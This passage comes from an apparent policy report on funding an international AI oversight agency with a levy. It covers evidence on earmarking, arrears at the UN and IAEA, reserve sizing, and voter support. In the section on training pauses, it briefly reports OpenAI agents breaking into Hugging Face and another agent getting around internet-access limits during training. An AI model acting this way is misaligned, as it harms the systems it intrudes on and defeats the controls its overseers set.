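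The sales tax estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 56 cents, which overlaps with Evans and Zhang's range for lotteries. The result for highways depends on the form of the equation. When the equation separates earmarked from unearmarked revenue, a dollar of earmarked petrol tax is associated with $1.20 of highway spending, compared with $1.44 for a dollar of unearmarked petrol tax.

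Crowley and Hoffer updated the study for a chapter in Hoffer and Nesbit's *For your own good* (2018). They found very little statistical evidence that an earmarked dollar raises spending on its purpose by more than an unearmarked dollar from the same tax. Personal income tax earmarked for education was an exception. An earmarked dollar was associated with 76 cents of school spending and an unearmarked dollar with 25 cents, a somewhat larger gap than in the lottery studies.

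### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different effects. Dye and McGuire asked how an extra earmarked dollar affects spending on its purpose, whereas Novarro asked how much more it adds than an unearmarked dollar. An earmarked dollar could raise that spending but add little more than an unearmarked one if the purpose would have received much of the money anyway. The type of revenue probably matters too. A lottery is a separate and visible source of money, while an earmarked share of an old sales tax is easy for legislators to forecast and offset.

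The harder problem in measuring an earmark's effect is that states choose whether to have one. If voters who care about schools are more likely to demand an earmark, the states that have one would have spent more on schools anyway, and comparing them with other states overstates its effect. If a state introduces an earmark because its school budget is shrinking, the earmark looks useless even when it prevented a deeper cut.

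A convincing estimate needs a change in earmarked revenue that is unrelated to demand for the service. A run of large jackpots might provide one by raising lottery profits in some years and not others. So might a court ruling that forces a state to reserve money it used to pool. Researchers could then compare the change in that state's spending with the change in similar states. Bell and colleagues used a similar design, but the states in their study chose when to adopt an earmark.

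Nobody could run such a test on a single international agency, because there would be no second agency with different funding to compare it with. As a rough guess from the lottery studies, a levy dollar might add about 50 cents to an established agency's budget, which is 20 to 40 cents more than a pooled dollar would add. The levy dollar would probably add more in the early years, when there is less existing funding to displace.

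### The Nuclear Waste Fund

These estimates all assume that somebody spends the earmarked money. The United States collected nuclear waste disposal fees for about three decades but left most of the proceeds unspent.

Under a 1982 law, customers of nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund. In return, the Department of Energy was to start collecting spent fuel by January 31, 1998. Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces background material for a House hearing, reports that Congress approved a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. The department has still not opened a repository.

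The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* puts total income since 1983 at $62.9 billion. Nuclear companies paid $21.8 billion of that, and most of the rest was interest. The department has spent $11.5 billion, or 18% of the income, which left $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025. In that fiscal year the balance earned about $1.9 billion, while the department spent $22 million on the whole programme, partly from general revenue.

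The money remains unspent because the law restricts its use in two ways. *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste* (Zaremba, 2026) points out that the Fund is reserved for nuclear waste and that Congress must also approve any spending. Congress last appropriated money for Yucca Mountain over a decade ago, and federal law doesn't allow permanent disposal anywhere else. The Fund invests its balance in government bonds, so the Treasury has in effect borrowed the money for general spending. The Fund was therefore never a strong earmark.

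In November 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for state utility regulators, who objected that customers were still paying for disposal when the government had no plan for it. The department stopped collecting the fee, worth about $750 million a year, in May 2014. Utilities also sued over the cost of storing fuel that the government should have taken. Courts ordered that compensation come from general taxation instead of the Waste Fund, and the total has reached $12.2 billion. In fiscal year 2025 taxpayers paid $1.1 billion in damages, about 50 times what the department spent on the waste programme.

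The White House now wants Congress to restart the fee and end Yucca Mountain's status as the only legal site. Representative Mike Levin, who co-chairs the congressional caucus on spent fuel, replied that the government should first use the money it already has (Acharya, *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*, 2026). In July, five states signed non-binding agreements to consider taking waste in return for help with nuclear development (AP, *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help*, 2026), and West Virginia followed in September. A commentary in POWER, *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, warns that the administration may spend the Fund on reprocessing fuel, which would leave less for disposal.

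An AI agency would find it easier to spend its money, since it would mostly need staff and computers, not a community willing to accept a nuclear waste site. But a treaty could repeat the same legal mistake by reserving a levy for oversight while still requiring member states to approve each year's spending. States that wanted weak oversight could then block the budget while the money piled up, and companies could argue, as the utility regulators did, that they were paying for a service nobody provided. The drafters could reduce this risk by letting the agency spend levy revenue as it arrives, up to an agreed ceiling, unless members vote to stop it, so that a deadlock would leave the agency funded.

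## Is levy revenue steadier than contributions from states?

An agency with a steady workload can run short of money because its funding base shrinks, so that payers owe less (base risk), or because payers do not pay what they owe (payment risk).

Assessed contributions carry almost no base risk, because member states agree on a budget first and then divide it among themselves. If one member's economy shrinks, its share falls at the next revision of the scale and the other shares rise, but the total doesn't change. A fixed-rate levy carries base risk by design, and also payment risk if the money passes through national treasuries. An AI tax would provide the steady funding that Faivre and Cen hope for only if it lost less stability from swings in AI activity than it gained by avoiding the annual budget process.

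Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* and concluded that mandatory contributions are hard to secure but provide stability. Since he wrote that in October 2024, the United States, the largest contributor to the UN system, has paid some organisations late or only in part and has left others.

### What the UN's members owe

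The United Nations' regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. The United States owes 22% of it, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, on a scale based largely on national income, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

By the end of September 2025, the United States owed the UN $1.5 billion, and the UN had borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, a reserve for covering late payments. Its head of management, Catherine Pollard, expected to start drawing on a second reserve in October, after which only spare cash from closed tribunals would remain, according to a UN summary of her briefing. In January, Guterres wrote to members that the UN had survived late payment before, but that decisions not to pay at all had now been formally announced (Massoud, 2026). He warned that the money could run out by July. Members had already cut the 2026 budget by about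 7%, according to CTV News, and had largely accepted a plan to remove almost 19% of staff posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

| Date | Unpaid regular-budget dues, all members | State of the UN's cash |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.87 billion | Working Capital Fund fully borrowed |
| December 2025 | $1.57 billion, equal to about 42% of the year's budget | Warning that money could run out by July |
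| Autumn 2026 | $1.46 billion | Some relief after large payments in September |

China and the United States provided most of the relief, paying $641 million and $725 million in September 2026. The American money arrived the week before the General Assembly opened. An American official had said any payment would depend on further UN reform, according to UNN's *The US paid off part of its debt to the UN*, which relays a Reuters report. The voting rules probably mattered too. A state can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears exceed two years of dues, and the payment kept the United States below that limit for 2027.

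American dues are about $759 million a year, or 22% of the current budget. On the regular budget alone, the payment therefore reduced the American debt from about 2.7 years of dues to 1.7. Under such a rule, a state can owe almost two years of dues indefinitely and still vote. If its dues are 22% of the budget, the agency stays short of up to 44% of one year's budget, although its annual income recovers once the debt stops growing.

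The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is in a similar position. By 31 August 2026 the United States had paid nothing towards the FAO's 2026 budget and owed a total of $156 million plus €102 million, more than twice its dues for the year, according to the FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026). Britain had also paid nothing for 2026, but it had no older debts, which suggests that it was merely late.

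A legislature can also cap its country's contribution below the amount the organisation assesses. In 1994 Congress capped American payments for UN peacekeeping at 25% of the total. The UN now assesses the United States 26.15% of a $5.4 billion budget, so the cap alone adds about $62 million a year to American peacekeeping arrears. The cap, late payments and other withholdings had brought those arrears to $2.95 billion by September 2026.

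Most UN members pay their dues. India's delegate told the General Assembly's budget committee in October that 141 members had paid their regular dues in full by the end of September, and that one state owed more than 90% of the arrears, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). So assessed contributions are about as stable as Curl thought, except that the UN depends heavily on one payer. An AI agency would have the same problem with that state, the United States, since many of the largest AI companies are American.

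### When a large payer leaves

A state that withholds its dues still owes them, but it can stop owing new ones by leaving the organisation. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026. That month, President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, including the UN's climate convention. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in December, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*.

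When a member with a 22% share leaves, the others have to pay 28% more to keep the budget unchanged. A reserve gives them time to negotiate that increase but can't replace it.

If the United States left an AI agency, the agency's inspectors would presumably lose access to American data centres and developers, and so lose a large part of their work. That might be a bigger problem than the lost money. The agency's costs would fall along with its income, but it would also be less useful, and no funding rule can do much about that.

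### The nuclear inspectors

Curl calls the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the most cited example of an international body that develops and enforces standards. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, so it is also the closest existing match for an agency that would verify limits on AI.

Under the IAEA's financial rules, members must pay their dues within thirty days of being billed or by the first day of the financial year, whichever is later. Many pay late. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. By June more than half the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could cover its operations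 only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, John Carlson and John Tilemann argue that the United States and China, which together owe about 45% of the dues, increasingly pay late. Theirs is an opinion column, but the European statements confirm the shortage. Carlson and Tilemann think the threat of losing a vote after two years has so far prevented long defaults. Even so, late payment forces the agency to reschedule some work and cancel other work. The shortage had not stopped inspections by September, when inspectors were still working at Iran's Bushehr power plant.

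The column also describes a slower loss. In the 1980s the main Western contributors began to insist that the budgets of UN agencies grow no faster than inflation, and later that they not grow at all, even to keep up with prices. At 3% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its purchasing power. The agency would have to shrink even if every member paid in full and on time. A levy charged as a percentage of AI spending would at least tend to rise with prices.

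Governments may not pay more reliably for agencies they consider important. In October, Washington was reportedly limiting its funding for two international nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said that both directly advance American national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). If security agencies can have their funding limited, an AI agency probably could too.

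### Agencies that live on fees and carbon credits

Some international bodies avoid this problem because their money comes from levies on an activity and never enters a national budget. They have a mixed record on base risk, the risk that revenue falls because the levied activity shrinks.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that runs international systems for patent and trademark applications, gets more than 90% of its income from fees. By WIPO's count, international patent applications fell by 4.5% in the 2009 recession, from about 163,000 to 156,000, and returned to about 163,000 in 2010. Trademark applications fell by about 16% that year. In 2023, patent applications fell by 1.8% to about 273,000, their first decline in 14 years. WIPO's income grew even in the first year of the pandemic, from about 457 million Swiss francs in 2019 to about 468 million in 2020.

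The Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects that help poorer countries cope with climate change, did much worse. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, it received 2% of the credits issued to emission-cutting projects in developing countries, which it then sold. In 2010 a credit sold for more than €10. By the end of 2012 the price had fallen below €1, as Europe's recession and an oversupply of credits reduced demand. The fund had made nearly $190 million from credits by then, or roughly $50 million a year since it began selling them in 2009. Over the next five years it made only about $10 million, or $2 million a year. It lost almost all of its earmarked income even though the earmark was strong and nobody broke the treaty. Governments' voluntary contributions kept it going.

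WIPO charges a fee set in francs for each application, so its income depends mainly on the number of applications. The Adaptation Fund received a share of the credits themselves, so its income depended on both the number of credits and their price, which collapsed.

Revenue from an AI levy could rise or fall depending on how the levy is charged. If the price of a token fell by 90% while the number sold tripled, a levy on the value of tokens, like the one in Casar's bill, would lose 70% of its revenue, while a fixed charge per token would raise three times as much as before. A percentage charge works where prices rise with general inflation, but it is a poor choice for something that gets cheaper quickly. A fixed charge per token or per hour of computing would be closer to WIPO's fee, although the treaty would need a way to adjust the rate.

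WIPO's record overstates how steady an AI levy would be, though, because its fees come from a very large number of applicants in many industries. Curl counts only about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built. Decisions by two or three of them could substantially reduce the oversight agency's income.

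WIPO's fees are also fairly easy to collect, because inventors want their applications processed and WIPO won't process them without payment. No legislature has to vote on the fees. An AI company gets no comparable service from an inspection it would rather avoid. States could create a similar incentive by refusing to license a training run until the company had paid. Without such a condition, levy revenue would be exposed, like WIPO's fees, to a fall in the activity being charged for, but would have little of their protection against non-payment.

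### How large a reserve would the agency need?

Suppose an agency needs 100 units of money a year and is funded only by a levy that raises 130 in each of the first two years, 60 in each of the next two, and 130 in the fifth. The levy raises enough overall, averaging 102 a year. But even if the agency saves its surpluses, it needs an opening reserve of 20 to cover its costs in the fourth year.

| Year | Levy revenue | Surplus or shortfall | Reserve at the end of the year |
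|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | | | 20 |
| 1 | 130 | +30 | 50 |
| 2 | 130 | +30 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | −40 | 40 |
| 4 | 60 | −40 | 0 |
| 5 | 130 | +30 | 30 |

This depends on the good years coming first. The agency would need 80 if it opened in the two bad years, or if it had to give up its surpluses. The rule for dividing surpluses therefore matters as much as how much the levy raises.

The UN's financial rules require it to credit any unspent part of the budget back to members, including money that they never paid or paid too late to spend. The UN therefore can't build up a reserve in good years, and it may begin the next year with even less cash. Australia's delegate, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, complained of an obligation to return "funds that were never received in the first place", according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins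 Resumed Session*. China's delegate replied that the largest contributor's arrears were the root cause of the problem and that keeping the credits would not solve it. He had a point, but being able to save still makes an agency much safer. On 30 June 2026 members revised the rules to ease the cash shortage temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

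If the agency were funded by assessed contributions instead, a state that owed 22% of the budget and withheld it for two years would leave a gap of 44. Under the levy, the gap is 20 if the agency saves its surpluses and 80 if it doesn't. The agency would recover the 44 if the state later paid what it owed, but no one repays a shortfall in levy revenue.

A reserve also lets an agency be lenient with members that can't pay. Curl describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis in 2011, so that Greece could keep funding its own research institutes without losing its membership. He thinks an AI agency should offer similar flexibility but also be able to penalise members that refuse to pay, for example by cutting off their access to model evaluations or emergency help. Withholding emergency help would be hard if the member hosted frontier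 developers, because if one of their models caused an emergency there, other countries would want the agency to respond whether or not the host had paid.

### One country has most of the computing power

The comparison changes when a levy passes through national treasuries, because computing power is much more concentrated than national income. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in the United States and about 15% in China. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total and dates from the spring of 2025. Much has been built since, so the shares may have moved, but only a large error would bring the American share down to near 22%.

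Under a shared national levy that yields 100 a year, a state with 75% of the base would collect 75. If it kept the money for two years, the agency would be short by 150. A state could also have reason to withhold its share in a year when the levy was already weak. If the United States did so in years 3 and 4 of the example, the agency would receive 15 a year. Even with 60 saved from the good years, it would need an opening reserve of 110, more than a full year's budget.

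| Funding and event | Opening reserve needed for a budget of 100 |
|---|---|
| Levy falls to 60 for two years, surpluses saved | 20 |
| Levy falls to 60 for two years, surpluses returned | 80 |
| Assessed contributions, state owing 22% withholds for two years | 44 |
| Compute-based assessment, state owing 75% withholds for two years | 150 |
| Shared levy falls to 60 and state with 75% of the base withholds in both years, surpluses saved | 110 |
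| Same events, surpluses returned | 170 |

A compute-based assessment does remove the risk that income falls when the base shrinks. Curl gives two existing examples of contributions tied to activity. Members of the International Maritime Organization pay according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and members of the World Trade Organization according to their trade. If every fleet shrank by a third, the maritime organization could still divide the same budget among its members. But an AI agency on this model would depend on the United States and China for about 90% of its income, twice their share at the IAEA. Curl recommends capping members' contributions. With a cap of 22%, the reserve needed to cover two years of American withholding falls back to 44, but other states would have to pay far more than their share of the computing power.

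Revenue from a direct international levy would be just as concentrated, and the host state could still block collection. But that takes more effort than leaving an item out of a budget, and the American record suggests that the country often fails to pay simply because of delay or a mismatch between its fiscal year and the UN's. A direct levy would prevent those missed payments, and a shared levy might too if national law made the transfer automatic.

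The concentration of payers also bears on how much influence they have over the agency, which is a separate worry.

### When the companies stop training

In the reserve example, the agency's needs stay at 100 throughout. In practice, the agency may have more work in years when AI companies cut back, because one reason companies cut back is that something has gone wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their AI training in 2026. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training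 environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on its internet access during training, and the company halted more work on its most capable models, including some uses of finished ones, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

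An international agency would have been busy in those months investigating the incidents, checking that the pauses were real and judging when training could safely restart. Its revenue would have depended on the levy base.

| Levy base | Likely effect of a pause in training |
|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Falls at once |
| All computing power used, or electricity | Falls only if the chips stand idle, since companies can use them to serve customers |
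| Tokens or AI revenue | Little change at first, then a fall if new models arrive late or companies restrict existing ones |
| Chips owned or data-centre capacity | No change at first, then a fall if companies cancel expansion |

The pauses of 2026 were too short and too limited to cut revenue severely, even from a levy on training. If every company had stopped all training for two weeks, such a levy would have lost about 4% of a year's revenue. But if governments imposed a year-long pause, the levy would raise almost nothing that year. Verifying such a pause is one of the main tasks proposed for an international agency, so the revenue would be missing when the agency needed it for this work.

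An agency needs a larger reserve if its costs rise in bad years. In the example, if the agency needed 120 instead of 100 in years 3 and 4, it would have to start with a reserve of 60 instead of 20, even if it saved every surplus.

A levy on the computing power used in frontier training best fits the purpose, but its revenue is the least reliable. A levy on computing capacity is less targeted, because much of that capacity serves ordinary customers, but a company owes it whether or not its chips are in use. Companies can also shrink any tax base by building less or, as Faivre and Cen warn, by moving computing to countries with lower taxes.

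One compromise is a minimum bill, like the one Ohio sets for large data centres' electricity. They must pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Ohio's regulators wanted to keep other customers from paying for unneeded power lines, but the rule also steadies the utility's income. With a similar minimum on an AI levy, a company that owed 130 in a good year would owe at least 110.5 in a bad one. The agency in the example could then get through the two bad years without any opening reserve. The drawback is that a company that stopped training would save much less tax than under a pure training levy, so it would have less reason to pause.

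## Do voters accept a levy more readily when its revenue is dedicated?

Legislators deciding whether to pass an AI levy will want to know what voters think. The best evidence on whether earmarking revenue increases voters' support comes from environmental taxes, which, like an AI levy, apply to an activity that can harm other people. Economists call a tax set to match such harm a Pigouvian tax, and they tend to like these taxes much more than voters do.

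Earmarking makes environmental taxes more popular in many countries. In a 2007 poll of 22,000 people in 21 countries, 50% supported higher energy taxes, and 77% did if the money went to energy efficiency or cleaner fuels. The increase is hardly surprising, because the second question paired the tax with something people want. The poll also doesn't show how high a tax they would accept, or whether another use of the money would have raised support as much.

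### Fuel tax in Norway

In *A choice experiment on fuel taxation and earmarking in Norway*, Sælen and Kallbekken (2010) tried to answer both questions. They sent an online survey to 2,777 Norwegian adults, and 1,177 completed it. Each respondent chose eight times between two proposals, each combining a rise in fuel tax of up to 4 kroner a litre with a use for the revenue. The government could spend the money as it liked, cut income tax mainly for people on low incomes, or pay for environmental measures such as public transport, cycle paths and clean technology.

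From these choices Sælen and Kallbekken estimated how much each feature mattered. In their most general model, the average voter scores a tax rise as follows:

score = −0.751 × rise in kroner + 1.665 if the money is for environmental measures + 0.256 if it is for redistribution

In the model, leaving the tax unchanged scores 0.841, because people tend to prefer what they already have. A rise of 1 krone with no stated use scores −0.751. The gap of 1.592 gives the rise predicted support of 1/(1 + e^1.592), or 17%. If the money goes to environmental measures, the average voter accepts a rise of up to about 1.10 kroner, the point at which the rise and the unchanged tax score the same.

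| Use of the extra revenue | Predicted support for a rise of 1 krone | Rise that a quarter of voters would support |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 17% | 0.34 kroner |
| Income redistribution | 29% | 1.38 kroner |
| Environmental measures | 51% | 3.39 kroner |

Earmarking the revenue for the environment tripled support, but only to a bare majority. A majority would accept an increase of at most about 20% in the existing tax. In the published version, with 1,147 respondents, Sælen and Kallbekken (2011) put the limit at 15% and found that most voters would cut fuel taxes if the revenue were not earmarked.

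Voters' preferences also varied a good deal. If they follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about 19% of voters would rather leave the money unreserved than dedicate it to environmental measures, and about 44% would rather leave it unreserved than dedicate it to redistribution. An earmark therefore loses some supporters and gains others, and a poorly chosen one may gain few.

### Carbon tax in Geneva

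The increase was smaller in Switzerland. For *Effectiveness, earmarking and labeling*, Baranzini and Carattini (2016) interviewed 338 people on the streets of Geneva in the winter of 2012–13 about a carbon tax of 120 francs a tonne. The tax would have raised the price of petrol by about 15% and heating fuel by about 30%. When the interviewers didn't say how the government would use the revenue, 49% accepted the tax. The interviewers then asked people to rank several uses and suppose the government had chosen their favourite, and acceptance rose to 64%.

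As Baranzini and Carattini acknowledge, no government could produce that result, because it can't give every voter a different earmark. They also counted the 93 respondents who answered "do not know" as opponents when calculating the 49%. A little under a quarter of the sample had actually said no, so some of the rise to 64% may have come from undecided people making up their minds once they knew what the money was for.

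When the interviewers asked people for the highest increase in energy prices they would accept, the average answer was only 7%. Many who agreed to the original tax would evidently have preferred a lower one.

### Voting with money at stake

Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, so people may claim to support taxes that they would vote against. Laboratory experiments get closer to a real vote because the result affects what participants earn. *Pigouvian Policies in the Lab* (Kroll, Cherry and Kallbekken, 2017) describes a typical set-up. Five people buy goods from an automated seller, and each purchase imposes costs on the other buyers. Without a policy to limit purchases, they buy too much. From time to time they vote on whether to adopt one, and the result is binding.

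Many people vote against policies that would make their group richer. In one experiment with 160 participants, a tax that should have raised total earnings by 27% got 47.5% of the vote when the alternative was no policy. A lower tax, which should have raised earnings by 18%, got 64%. Lowering the rate won about as many votes as earmarking did in Geneva, although the settings differ too much for an exact comparison.

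In *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?*, Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry varied who received the revenue. Support seemed to rise when the money went to more narrowly targeted groups, but Kroll and colleagues later described the effect of earmarking in these experiments as small, like the effect of calling the tax a "fee". Real money may make people more cautious than a survey does. In real life, support may also depend on whether the tax pays for a solution to the problem, such as buses or clean technology. The experiments couldn't test this because a laboratory market has no such solutions to fund, so participants could see only who would get the cash.

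Targeting revenue can also reduce support for a tax. Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry's *Pigouvian tax aversion and inequity aversion in the lab* (2010) found, in another experimental market, that people were less willing to accept a tax when its revenue was shared more unequally. Their own earnings didn't fully explain their votes. People seem to care whether the recipients deserve the money, so a levy could lose support if its revenue looked like a subsidy for a privileged agency.

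An earmark packages a tax that people dislike with spending that they like. Waage Skjeflo (2024) points out in slides on public support for policy packages that it is trivial to show that adding a popular but costly subsidy makes a package more popular. A fair test has to hold the benefits constant. Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl (2023) did this in an online market with 1,641 participants, using taxes, subsidies and mixtures of the two that gave identical payoffs. Support for a mixture was the average of support for its two parts. For example, if 40% of people backed the tax and 70% backed the subsidy, about 55% would back the mixture.

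Earmarking an AI levy for oversight would presumably work in a similar way, by giving the tax some of the popularity of AI oversight. Even a weak earmark could win votes if voters care about oversight, but it would add little support if they don't.

### Why would an earmark persuade anyone?

One explanation is that people don't trust the government with their money. If so, any definite use should reassure them about equally, unless they think one cause is worthier than another. In Norway, dedicating the revenue to the environment increased support far more than dedicating it to people on low incomes. Norwegians who thought the government spent tax money badly were also less attracted to either earmark than others were. An earmark is a government promise, and people who expect ministers to waste money may also expect them to break it.

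Baranzini and Carattini found the opposite in Geneva. Among people who hadn't accepted the tax at first, those who distrusted the government were more likely to change their minds once they could choose how to use the revenue. But 93% of the sample trusted the government, so only about two dozen people didn't, and some of them may have accepted the tax from the start. The Norwegian evidence is better, but trust was high there too. In *The demand for earmarking*, a study of Norwegian focus groups, Kallbekken and Aasen (2010) found seemingly more trust in government than similar studies had found elsewhere. Distrust could matter more in countries where people trust the government less, such as those where a government has already diverted an earmarked fund.

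Another explanation is that people doubt that a tax can change behaviour, so they expect an environmental tax to help the environment only if the revenue is spent on environmental measures. About 80% of the Norwegian sample agreed that fuel taxes need an environmental earmark to have an environmental effect. Those who fully agreed were willing to pay about 1 krone more per litre for the earmark than people with no opinion. In Geneva, 52% expected that the carbon tax would not reduce energy use and emissions.

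Economists regard this as a mistake. Sælen and Kallbekken report that in a laboratory experiment, only 23% of participants correctly answered that the tax would increase the group's earnings, even though they had just traded in the market. When the experimenters explained how the tax worked, 51% answered correctly.

Correcting the mistake might not be enough, because Andreassen and colleagues found that believing a tax works doesn't by itself produce support for it. In Geneva, people who expected the tax to work were more likely to be won over by an earmark, so the earmark didn't simply reassure doubters. Opponents of a tax may say it won't work because they dislike it, which would explain part of the link between doubt and opposition.

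Some evidence suggests that explaining a policy increases support for it. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022. Three beliefs strongly predicted support for a climate policy: that it would reduce emissions, that it would be fair to poorer households and that it wouldn't hurt the respondent's own household. Concern about climate change didn't predict support, because most people were already worried. A video on how three policies worked, including a carbon tax with cash transfers, increased support among respondents randomly chosen to watch it, while a video on the damage from climate change had little effect. The first video covered both the policies' effect on emissions and who would gain or lose, so the result doesn't show which part persuaded people.

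Voters' doubt about taxes is mostly justified for AI, because a levy wouldn't do much by itself to make AI safer. A 1% charge on computing power might slow companies a little, but it wouldn't help anyone identify dangerous models. The safety would come from the inspectors the money pays for. Voters could see the point of an earmarked levy without understanding how taxes change behaviour, so this mechanism may be stronger for AI oversight than for fuel. The video experiment suggests that governments should explain what the inspectors would do, and not just warn people about AI.

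Sælen and Kallbekken give most weight to the link between the tax and its purpose. To test whether people were just choosing their favourite cause, they looked at 258 respondents who cared about the effect of fuel taxes on the poor and not at all about the environmental effects of driving. Even this group preferred the environmental earmark, which counted 1.7 times as much as redistribution.

But the environmental measures included buses, cycle paths and noise barriers, which people can enjoy without caring about the environment. Personal benefit predicted support for the environmental earmark more strongly than Sælen and Kallbekken's conclusion suggests. They estimated that people who fully agreed they would benefit valued the earmark at about 3.3 kroner a litre more than people who fully disagreed. The gap between people who fully agreed and fully disagreed that a fuel tax needs the earmark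 to work was only 0.7 kroner. Some respondents may have claimed a personal benefit because they liked the policy, but the difference between the two gaps is large.

This is less encouraging for AI oversight. A commuter can see a new bus lane, but hardly anyone will notice that an agency has inspected a training run. If the agency prevents a disaster, people may never know they benefited.

### Would people rather have the cash?

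A government could also use the revenue for tax cuts or payments to households. Voters seem less keen on tax cuts than economists, who often favour cutting taxes that discourage work or investment. In Geneva, 60% wanted to spend the revenue on environmental projects, help for affected households came second, and only a small minority chose tax rebates for households and firms. In 2015, 92% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to replace value-added tax with an energy tax. The vote is weak evidence about modest rebates, because both the tax and the tax cut were very large and the government opposed the proposal.

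Redistribution helps more in some countries than others. In Norway, it raised predicted support by 12 percentage points, compared with 34 for the environmental earmark. *How to avoid another Yellow Vests movement* (2023) reports a choice experiment with 10,000 people in Poland, where redistribution only slightly reduced a strong aversion to a carbon tax. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found more support across 20 countries when the revenue went to the poorest households than when everyone got the same payment. In a German study they cite, people preferred equal payments to payments for the poorest, and preferred green investment to both.

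Voters can also fail to notice money returned to them. Switzerland already had a carbon tax on heating fuel and returned part of the revenue to households through lower health insurance bills, but only 40% of the Geneva sample knew the tax existed. Telling people about the money doesn't necessarily raise support. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe an experiment in Canada and Switzerland, where people underestimated their carbon rebates. Learning the true amount barely changed opinion in Switzerland and made Canadians less supportive.

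These results suggest that an AI levy for oversight could be more popular than one that financed a small general tax cut, but not that it would be more popular than one that helped workers, which is the purpose of most current American proposals. In the fuel-tax study, only one of the two earmarks was obviously connected with driving, whereas oversight and help for displaced workers both address problems that AI may cause. Someone who fears losing their job has a personal reason to prefer help for workers, and that money would probably be spent nearer to where they live.

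### From surveys to ballots

The Geneva survey's 49% was close to the 46.6% of Swiss voters who supported an energy conservation package in a 2000 referendum. This is mildly reassuring about how well surveys predict votes, but the proposals differed and the referendum took place 12 years before the survey. Baranzini and Carattini suggest that their respondents worried little about jobs and competitiveness because business groups weren't campaigning at the time. Before important votes, such groups lobby heavily and warn that industry will leave. AI companies could do the same, so early polls might overstate how many people would eventually vote for a levy.

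Support for a tax can also grow after it begins. Most people in Stockholm were hesitant about a rush-hour toll before a trial, according to the Research Council of Norway. Within a few months they noticed less noise and pollution and fewer accidents, and a majority then voted to keep the toll. A trial would probably raise support for an AI levy less, since voters would have no such improvements to notice. It might still reassure them that the levy hadn't made the services they use much more expensive.

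A new levy would first have to overcome people's preference for leaving things as they are. In the Norwegian model, raising the tax at all reduced support by as much as an extra 1.12 kroner a litre did. Drivers had already paid that tax for years, and voters might resist an entirely new one more.

However, the people in all these studies expected to pay the tax themselves, whereas AI companies would pay an AI levy, at least at first. Voters may find such a levy easier to accept even without an earmark. If 70% already supported it, an earmark could add at most 30 points, less than the 34 it added in Norway. An earmark might have a larger effect if voters expected companies to pass the cost on to them.

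### Sending the money abroad

The Norwegian and Geneva surveys covered spending at home, but not sending the revenue to an international agency. Sælen and Kallbekken cite research in which people wanted visible benefits from environmental taxes, preferably local ones, and an international agency would offer neither. Some voters might still prefer one to a national regulator, because they think AI crosses borders or because they distrust their own government. Without a direct test, it is hard to say whether they would outnumber the voters who prefer a national regulator.

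A survey could test whether dedicating the revenue raises support by describing the same AI levy to everyone and randomly varying where the money goes. The options could be the general budget, a national AI regulator, an international agency or support for workers. Comparing responses to the regulator and the international agency would show how much support a government loses by sending the money abroad. The survey should also state the rate and who pays, since a lower rate may win as many votes as an earmark.

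The studies of fuel and carbon taxes compared an earmark with revenue that had no stated use. States could instead pay the levy into their general budgets and fund an AI agency through assessed contributions. The survey would be much more useful if some respondents heard about this arrangement, with the same agency and budget. If they supported it as much as the earmarked levy, governments could win public support by explaining what the agency would do, without reserving any revenue for it.

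## Would governments and AI companies accept a levy paid to an international agency?

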